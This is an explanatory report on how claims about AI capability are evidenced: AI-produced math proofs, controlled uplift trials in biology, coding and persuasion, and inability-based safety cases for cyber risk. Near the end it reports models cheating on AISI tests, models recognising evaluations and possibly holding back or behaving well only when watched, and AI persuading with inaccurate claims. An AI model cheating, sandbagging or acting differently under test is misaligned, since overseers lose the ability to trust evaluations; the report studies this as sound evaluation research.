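The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. On this account, the agents produced the mathematical argument, but people chose the problem, moved resources to the most promising approach and passed ideas between groups, much as a research supervisor does.

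The agents also relied on earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to stack infinitely many well-behaved solutions to form a singularity. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that their method required an outside force that wasn't smooth, so it did not solve the official problem. The remaining step, making the force smooth, was hard, but the agents did not have to devise the whole approach themselves.

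The dispute over credit concerns more recent work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a solution to a version of the Euler problem about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. According to The Rundown AI, Buckmaster said he had entered drafts into Codex and that OpenAI didn't answer when he asked whether the drafts had been used in training. He also said he didn't know whether OpenAI had drawn on his and Alpöge's data.

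OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before its release. It also says that its proofs differ significantly from theirs, and that in its own Euler result no outside force acts on the fluid. It "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but it considers this unlikely. Outsiders can compare the published proofs, but they can't check whether the pair's data helped because they can't inspect the training data.

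If the system had learned from the pair's drafts, it would have needed less ability of its own, so the proof would be weaker evidence of what the model can do, though no less correct. The rumour alone was useful, because it encouraged OpenAI to devote a great deal of computing power to problems that might otherwise have seemed hopeless. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

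The proof has held up better than OpenAI's handling of it. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but could learn little from the dense 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

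### How many attempts failed

In April 2026, Tao described AI mathematics as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). In its next major release, in August, OpenAI published ten results and estimated that the tokens needed to find them cost roughly $2,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) took this to be the cost per result and noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success.

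The October release was more informative. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI also released estimates of the computing power used and summaries of some of the model's reasoning, but not its prompts.

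Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but this isn't a success rate because a family may contain several results, OpenAI left out successes it considered minor, and some of the published proofs may be wrong. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would show whether the successes came mostly from certain fields or from easier questions.

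It would also help to know who chose the problems. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had come up with some of them itself, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't reply when *Scientific American* asked about this. If a model can choose its own questions, it may choose ones it can answer, and a high success rate would then be weaker evidence of how well it would do on problems people give it.

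The cost of the Navier–Stokes proof is uncertain too. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that OpenAI said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. Both figures may be right, since customers pay more than the computing costs the company. Few university departments could afford either amount.

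### A test with the problems chosen in advance

*FrontierMath Erdős* deals with most of these gaps by choosing the problems and setting the budget before the models start. Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours. It works without human help or internet access, but it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. To succeed, it must produce a Lean proof or disproof that Comparator accepts.

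In the official run, GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but Epoch AI didn't count the result because it cost $405.

That third conjecture, number 1 on Bloom's website, dates from 1931. It concerns sets of *n* whole numbers in which every possible selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős believed that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

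Epoch AI then made more attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, including the official run, Astra solved five conjectures.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
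| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A company could truthfully announce from this table that its model had settled an important Erdős problem for $47, even though all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. That total includes 172 failed attempts on 56 other conjectures. In the official run, the cost was about $10,000 per solution.

Adamczewski and Bloom think that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 use three distinct arguments, though they have examined the disproofs only superficially. If they are right, Astra's success is unlikely to be the result of a single lucky guess.

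The 3% score probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. The score also quickly became outdated as a measure of what AI could do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, shows that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Bloom chose the problems, so OpenAI could not have filled the list with easy ones. But OpenAI's newer model wasn't held to Epoch AI's rules, so its results aren't directly comparable with Astra's 3%.

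Epoch AI has published the benchmark's code and formal statements, so other researchers can repeat the test on any model they have access to. The model behind OpenAI's October work was still unreleased at the end of November, so they couldn't rerun that work and could only check the proofs. Checking the proof is enough to establish a mathematical result, but laboratory sciences have no equivalent of Lean. A claimed discovery in biology or chemistry usually needs another laboratory to repeat the experiment.

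### What mathematicians ask of companies and governments

In June 2026, before OpenAI's largest claims, mathematicians and other scholars issued the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, on how they thought mathematics should respond to AI (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026). They object to companies that announce results in press releases and blog posts without the information needed to evaluate them, and that understate earlier human work. They do not oppose the use of AI. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

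They ask companies that work with mathematicians to follow the standards they expect of their colleagues. These include:

- disclosing the tools and computing resources behind a result
- finding and crediting the earlier work that made it possible
- taking responsibility for errors
- publishing in peer-reviewed venues, with press releases only as a supplement
- letting employees speak openly about company policies

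They warn governments, "Don't believe the hype". Companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, so policymakers should consult experts, including mathematicians, rather than rely on press releases. The authors also ask for stronger legal protection for authors, more public oversight of the AI industry and investment in public computing. Michael Harris, one of the authors, told AFP that the main laboratories were using mathematics to attract investment (*Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*).

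OpenAI has followed some of this advice but rejects part of it. The declaration reserves credit and authorship for people. OpenAI replied in August that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the result was produced, though it accepted responsibility for the proofs' correctness. One can agree with OpenAI about this and still want it to credit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

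A good reply to the warning about hype is that a correct proof is strong evidence of ability, no matter who publicises it or why. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes results such as the unit distance disproof as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Critics don't need to trust OpenAI, because they can check the proof themselves. Anyone who took the warning to mean that the results were false would have been wrong about unit distance, and probably about Navier–Stokes too.

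But a correct proof can't replace the disclosures that the declaration asks for. Readers still depend on the company to learn how many attempts failed, how much its staff helped and what was in the training data. The October 2025 case also shows how useful expert advice can be, since Bloom could identify the mistake straight away.

Alper and colleagues are right to question whether success in mathematics shows that a model reasons well in general. Software can check formal proofs, so developers can generate vast numbers of problems and train models on the results. Lawyers and doctors often get no such clear verdict on their work, or get it only years later. Models may therefore improve faster in mathematics than in those jobs, and even if a model proved a Millennium Prize problem, that would be weak evidence that it could do them.

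## Controlled trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift, meaning how much more people achieve when they have an AI model, is a randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who works with AI and who works without it. A proof or a benchmark score shows what a model can produce, but uplift also depends on what people ask it, whether they notice its mistakes and how well they would have done without it.

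Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. They may be more skilled or have easier work, and a simple comparison would then make AI look more helpful than it is. Deciding by coin toss who uses AI tends to even out these differences. The remaining gap between the groups reflects the effect of AI plus some luck, and statisticians can estimate how much luck might have contributed.

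Such trials are expensive because learning a practical skill takes weeks and researchers usually have to pay people for their time, so most trials are small. Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set safe tasks that need similar skills. Companies also release new models in the time it takes to recruit people, run the trial and write it up.

### Novices in a laboratory

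Many biosecurity experts fear that chatbots could help untrained people make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of its kind, which tested part of this fear. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a real biology laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

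The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 participants had internet access with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked alone, without technical guidance, on five tasks that together imitated the production of a virus, using safe substitutes for anything dangerous.

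The researchers took several precautions against bias. Before the trial began, they registered the main outcome, which was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The team relaxed one success criterion after the sessions ended, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

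### Why "no significant difference" isn't "no effect"

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Hong and colleagues recruited enough people for a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected, a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. But the tasks were much harder than their pilot tests had suggested, and only nine people completed all three.

Suppose AI doubled a novice's chance of success, from 6.6% to 13.2%. On average, about five people would succeed in the internet group and ten in the AI group. But with five successes in the internet group, the AI group would need at least 13 for the difference to be significant under the team's test (Fisher's exact test, one-sided, at the 5% level). Repeating this calculation for every possible number of successes, and weighting each by its probability, gives a power of about 28%, so a trial of this size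 would miss a true doubling about 72% of the time.

Hong and colleagues give a slightly higher chance of detection, 36%, for an odds ratio of two, which here is a little less than a doubling. The choice of test may explain the difference, since the less conservative test they first planned to use would give about a 40% chance of detecting a doubling. They would have needed roughly 380 people in each group, five times as many as they had, for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling with Fisher's test.

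A null result from such a trial should change a reader's mind only a little. If a reader had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, learning only that the difference wasn't significant should lower their probability of a doubling from 50% to about 42%. The actual counts, four and five, are stronger evidence against a doubling, but they don't rule it out. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which includes a large reduction, no effect and more than a doubling.

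After the trial, the team combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. For a typical task of this kind, success was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. This analysis deserves less trust than a planned one, but other versions of the model gave similar overall estimates. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, and a threefold benefit is unlikely.

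Some of the details also suggest a benefit. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. It was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is less reliable because dropping people after random assignment can make the groups unequal. The AI group was ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

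### Written plans and practical work

Earlier studies of biological uplift mostly judged what people wrote. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, teams planned a fictional attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Experts rated the plans and found no significant difference in workability between the two groups. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot.

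This trial had only 15 teams, so it had the same problem as the laboratory trial. Walsh (2024) argued at the time, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, against treating RAND's findings, or those of a second recent study, as conclusive. OpenAI also published a study in early 2024, which Hong and colleagues group with the research on written planning and finding information.

By 2025, some results were different. Anthropic tested how much Claude Opus 4 helped novices with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants.

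In Zhang and colleagues' own study, 57 biology novices worked on difficult written and computer-based problems for up to 13 hours each. The models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet.

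The figures 4.16 and 1.4 aren't strictly comparable. The largest gain on any single test was about fourfold, so 4.16 can hardly be a simple average of the gains and probably comes from a statistical model. Some participants also had experience testing language models. Even so, the gap between the two figures is too large to ignore, and there are good reasons to expect one.

Unlike a written test, laboratory work requires a person to carry out the answer by hand, notice when something has gone wrong and start again before time runs out. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

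The novices also limited how much the models could help. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models often scored higher alone than the people using them, so some participants would have done better by copying the model's answer. In the laboratory, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

A written test can therefore show that AI supplies knowledge a novice lacks, but not that the novice can use it. The written results are more worrying if most would-be attackers are held back by a lack of knowledge, but the laboratory results are more relevant if the main obstacle is a lack of practical skill. Neither trial tested trained scientists, who would more easily spot a model's mistakes and might gain more from its help.

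### Developers who thought they were faster

Software is easier to study because researchers can watch people do their real jobs. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already contributed to and had known for an average of five years.

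Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported their own working times, which the researchers could check against screen recordings.

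Tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed. Before the tasks, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine-learning specialists 38%.

This trial had enough power to find an effect with only 16 people because it randomized tasks rather than people. Each developer worked under both conditions, which gave the researchers 246 completion times to compare. The laboratory trial's main outcome gave only one yes-or-no result per person. Even so, the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, which only narrowly excludes no effect.

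The recordings suggest that the extra time went into writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when AI was allowed. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it feel faster, although Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explains the slowdown.

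The finding applies to people who know a large, old and demanding project very well. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code, and developers slowed down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI cut the time for a simple artificial programming task by 56%. Both results can be right, and a firm should give more weight to the study whose tasks are more like its own work.

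If experienced people can use a tool for weeks and still be wrong about whether it saves them time, their testimony is weak evidence of uplift. Yet many claims about AI and productivity rest on such testimony.

### When people refuse to work without AI

In August 2025, METR began a larger version of the experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut completion times by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% shorter to 9% longer).

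METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although a pay cut to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

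Randomisation removes bias only among the tasks and people that enter the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the other seven, so it saves 15% overall. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. That is plausible, but the developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help, and the first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be, so nobody knows how much time AI would have saved on the missing tasks. Measuring time was also a problem, because some developers let AI agents work in the background while they did something else, and then found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

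Each remedy has a drawback. METR could pay more and run shorter, more intensive trials, but that would cost more per hour and leave less time for learning. Giving all developers the same fixed tasks would stop them from choosing their own, but the work would be less like what they normally do. Randomly assigning each developer to work with or without AI on all tasks would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but more developers might refuse to join, and the trial would have less statistical power.

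Surveys avoid the problem because nobody has to give up AI. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected their work. The median answer was a threefold gain for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times for three questions about the value of their work. The difference makes sense, since someone can use AI to build a dashboard quickly even if the dashboard isn't worth much.

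These answers probably overstate the real gains by a lot. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

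### A large effect in persuasion

Trials can also show that AI has a large effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation in which either an AI model or a person tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

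| Human persuaders | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers recruited debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and gave them favourable conditions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned for coaching that included practice against the AI, their results didn't improve significantly.

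The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Unlike the laboratory trial's finding of no difference, this one is informative, because the 95% interval excludes a gap of more than 1.7 points in either direction.

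The persuasion experiments could be that precise because conversations are short. The laboratory trial took over 22,000 hours of participants' time and produced nine successes. The 18,978 conversations in the persuasion experiments would have taken about 4,400 hours, at a typical 14 minutes each. Each conversation also gave a result on a continuous scale, so the researchers could learn from small changes as well as complete conversions.

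In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or a professional fundraiser. Compared with the control group, the model raised the average donation by 21.3p and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6p. This is better evidence than a change in stated opinion because people gave up real money, although a very small amount.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect among the people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. A campaign might benefit from the full effect if it reached voters the day before an election, but would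 keep little of it if it reached them several months earlier.

These experiments also compare AI with people, whereas the trials in biology and software test people who use AI. They show that a campaign could replace skilled persuaders in text conversations, but not how much better those persuaders would do with AI's help. The participants had agreed to take part and were paid. Outside a study, the hard part may be getting a stranger to read 294-word messages for a quarter of an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that reaching people may matter more than persuading them.

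They also found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Readers didn't reliably notice when the AI was untruthful, so the harm from persuasive AI depends heavily on whether its developers and users keep it truthful.

### What a trial must state to inform a decision

A trial can guide a decision only if someone says beforehand how large an effect would matter. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size to detect the effect they expected from pilot tests, which may not be the smallest effect that should worry a government. They note that experts disagree on how much help for novices counts as meaningful.

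Suppose a government had decided in advance to act if AI made novices at least three times as likely to succeed. The intervals for the main outcome and for a typical task both end at 2.62, so the trial would be fairly good evidence that these models didn't reach that threshold with these novices. If the government had chosen a doubling instead, the trial wouldn't have settled whether the models reached it. If nobody sets the threshold until the results are out, supporters of regulation can argue for a doubling and opponents for a tripling.

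The level should also refer to an actual success rate. Doubling a 6.6% chance adds nearly seven successes per hundred attempts, while doubling a 0.1% chance adds one per thousand. Whether either increase is tolerable depends on how many people would try and how much harm one success would cause.

A trial report must also state how quickly the result will become outdated. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. When Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, Anthropic had already released Claude Opus 4.6. Their title at least includes the date of the models, which many summaries of such research leave out.

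Null results go out of date fastest, for the same reason that claims that a model lacks a capability do, and also because users may get better at asking for help. METR's estimate for its returning developers changed in about a year from AI slowing them down to AI speeding them up, although its warning about missing tasks applies to the second estimate.

Researchers can't run an eight-week trial for every new model, and METR expects trials to become more expensive as working without AI takes participants relatively longer. But researchers can publish the full method, name the models and state in advance what would make a new trial necessary, such as a large improvement on a relevant test that doesn't need human participants.

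## Tests meant to show that a model is not dangerous

Trials with people take too long to repeat for every new model, so developers who want to show that a model can't help with serious harm mostly test the model by itself. They give it a task related to the harm, and if it fails, they argue that it can't help with the harm either. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power use the term "safety case" for a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case based on what the system can't do is called an inability argument.

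### How the argument is built

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote out an inability argument for hacking, because developers usually leave most of the reasoning unstated. It has five steps:

1. Name a path to harm. In their example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure.
2. Choose tasks that anyone on that path would have to master. They use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.
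3. Measure how well people do on the same tasks. The threshold is the score of a "cybersecurity apprentice", one level above the non-expert.
4. Draw out the model's best performance, with good tools, careful instructions and sometimes extra training.
5. If the model still scores below the threshold, conclude that it can't raise a non-expert to the apprentice's level.

To show that a model is dangerous, a tester needs a task about as hard as a real attack. An easier task is better for arguing that a model can't carry out an attack, because failing at something easy is stronger evidence of inability. AISI's simulated network The Last Ones has no active defenders, so a model's failure there is more reassuring than failure on a defended network would be, though success is also less alarming.

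For the same reason, Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest paths to harm. They argue that a model that can't help with a simple attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. This is a safer assumption about people than about AI. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* points out that models struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

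The template also lists "defeaters", which are ways the argument could fail. For example, testers may choose tasks it is bad at because their employer wants to release the model. Writing the steps down lets a critic see which tasks the testers chose and dispute the choice, but it doesn't prevent testers from choosing this way.

### What a run of failures is worth

Suppose a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, so the bound equals 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

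| Failures in a row | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

AISI often runs each task five times. A model that succeeds almost half the time could still fail all five runs, although failures across many similar tasks are together stronger evidence that it lacks the ability.

Testing alone can't establish that a probability is very small. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) want regulators to set a maximum acceptable risk for each kind of catastrophe, such as 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons, a figure they give as an illustration. Testers would need to see about 300,000 attempts fail in a row just to show that the success rate per attempt is below 1 in 100,000, and that rate isn't the same as the risk of a catastrophe.

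Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident without watching a reactor for tens of thousands of years, because they know how its parts fail. Nobody yet understands the inside of a language model well enough to do the same. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, where earlier flights had survived a known fault. That the fault had not caused a catastrophe before, he wrote, was "no guarantee that it will not the next time, unless it is completely understood".

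### Three out of ten and six out of ten

Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

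The exact 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the newer one. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Both versions can take over this network, and neither is likely to have a success rate below about 7%. The results don't show that the newer version is more reliable, let alone twice as reliable.

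The newer version probably is better at hacking, but the evidence comes from elsewhere. It also completed a second AISI range, Cooling Tower, which the first version had failed. Epoch AI found the earlier version very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability and the newer one much better at developing exploits, which are working methods of attacking a flaw. Epoch AI adds that people had confused the two versions, which share a name. A claim that "Mythos Preview" lacked some capability would therefore have been ambiguous.

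The 3/*n* rule bounds a model's success rate only for the token budget tested. On the same range, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and its *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones on a budget of less than 30 million. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have seen Mythos Preview fail all ten attempts and calculated an upper bound of 26%. That bound would have been correct for that budget but badly misleading about what the model could do.

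Thirty million tokens would cost an attacker about $70 at the rate AISI paid for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, the harder range it used in December. Prices differ between models, but criminals can afford sums of this size.

### What the argument takes for granted

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about advanced AI. They accept that tests could in principle show that people can't misuse an existing model, if the testers were better than any attacker at finding its dangerous abilities, but they think current tests fall well short of this.

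Testers can only test for paths to harm that they have thought of. Zero Energy gives some support to this concern. AISI didn't plant a route through the network, but both Astra models found one. Goemans and colleagues propose that developers watch for new kinds of attack after release and take the model offline if necessary. They acknowledge that this might not work, because the harm could come faster than the response, withdrawing a product is expensive, and a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

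The task also has to test the ability in question. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network it had to get through first. AISI rightly said that this didn't show the model to be bad at attacking industrial equipment. A real attacker might also do the difficult part and leave the rest to the model. Uplift trials are meant to measure the danger from that combination, which testing the model alone can't do.

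Testers have some advantages over attackers. They can work with a version of the model that has no safeguards, and they can fine-tune it, which means training it further on the task being tested. But attackers can do the same if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or somebody steals them. Goemans and colleagues add that a state may have better training data than the testers, such as a secret collection of software flaws. Evidence that amateur criminals could not do serious harm with a model may therefore not apply to a foreign intelligence service.

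Developers count on seeing milder abilities before dangerous ones, so that they have time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart call this assumption unjustified. Dangerous abilities may appear at the same time as the milder ones, or too soon afterward for scheduled tests to detect the milder ones first.

The evidence since then is mixed. In cyber security, the milder ability did come first and provided a warning, since models completed The Last Ones about eight months before AISI reported success on Zero Energy. But AISI misjudged how long the next step would take. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the range did not show how soon a newer model would succeed.

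### Why a failure may be the tester's

Barnett and Thiergart's best example is a test of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. In the original test, the model exploited 5% of the flaws. With a harness from another project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The low original score was therefore mostly due to the harness.

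Later work confirms that a model can also score low because the tester stopped too early. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far more tokens than such tests usually allow and let them keep submitting new answers.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
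|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-bench Pro were small partly because the limits were already high. The HealthBench result is more interesting because a budget about 600 times larger made almost no difference.

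Newer models usually score higher with large token budgets, so a fixed limit can hide more of their abilities. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best models complete hacking tasks that take an expert about two hours, with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to about 14 hours. As prices fall, an amateur may also be able to afford a budget that only a government would pay for today, even if nobody improves the model.

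These results partly answer one of Barnett and Thiergart's objections, that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out a model's best performance. Testers can at least plot the score against the token budget. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability, but if it levelled off long before, more tokens probably wouldn't help. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on The Last Ones levelled off, apparently because the model had reached the limit of its ability.

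But a flat curve doesn't rule out gains from better tools or further training. Naptime's first big improvement, from 5% to 71%, came from a different harness and needed only one attempt. McFadyen and colleagues warn that small gains in their study don't rule out larger ones with other set-ups.

Feedback also affects how much a model gains from a larger budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 8.3 when it didn't. Whether to give this feedback should depend on the harm being tested for. A hacker often finds out immediately whether an attack worked, so a hacking test without feedback could make the model look safer than it is.

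A success on a test sets a lower bound on a model's ability only if somebody has checked how the model achieved it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes AISI tests in which all five models sometimes broke the rules to get an answer. Barnett and Thiergart are therefore too confident when they say that successes "conclusively" establish that a model has an ability.

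### Models that recognise a test

Models are increasingly able to tell when somebody is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, scored 0.83 at telling them apart, which means that if it saw one record of each kind, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

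When a model recognises a test, testers can no longer assume that it would behave the same way in real use. This matters most in tests of what a model tends to do, since the model may behave well only when it detects a test. Recognising a test doesn't by itself make a model do worse on it, so in tests of ability, recognition matters if the model deliberately holds back.

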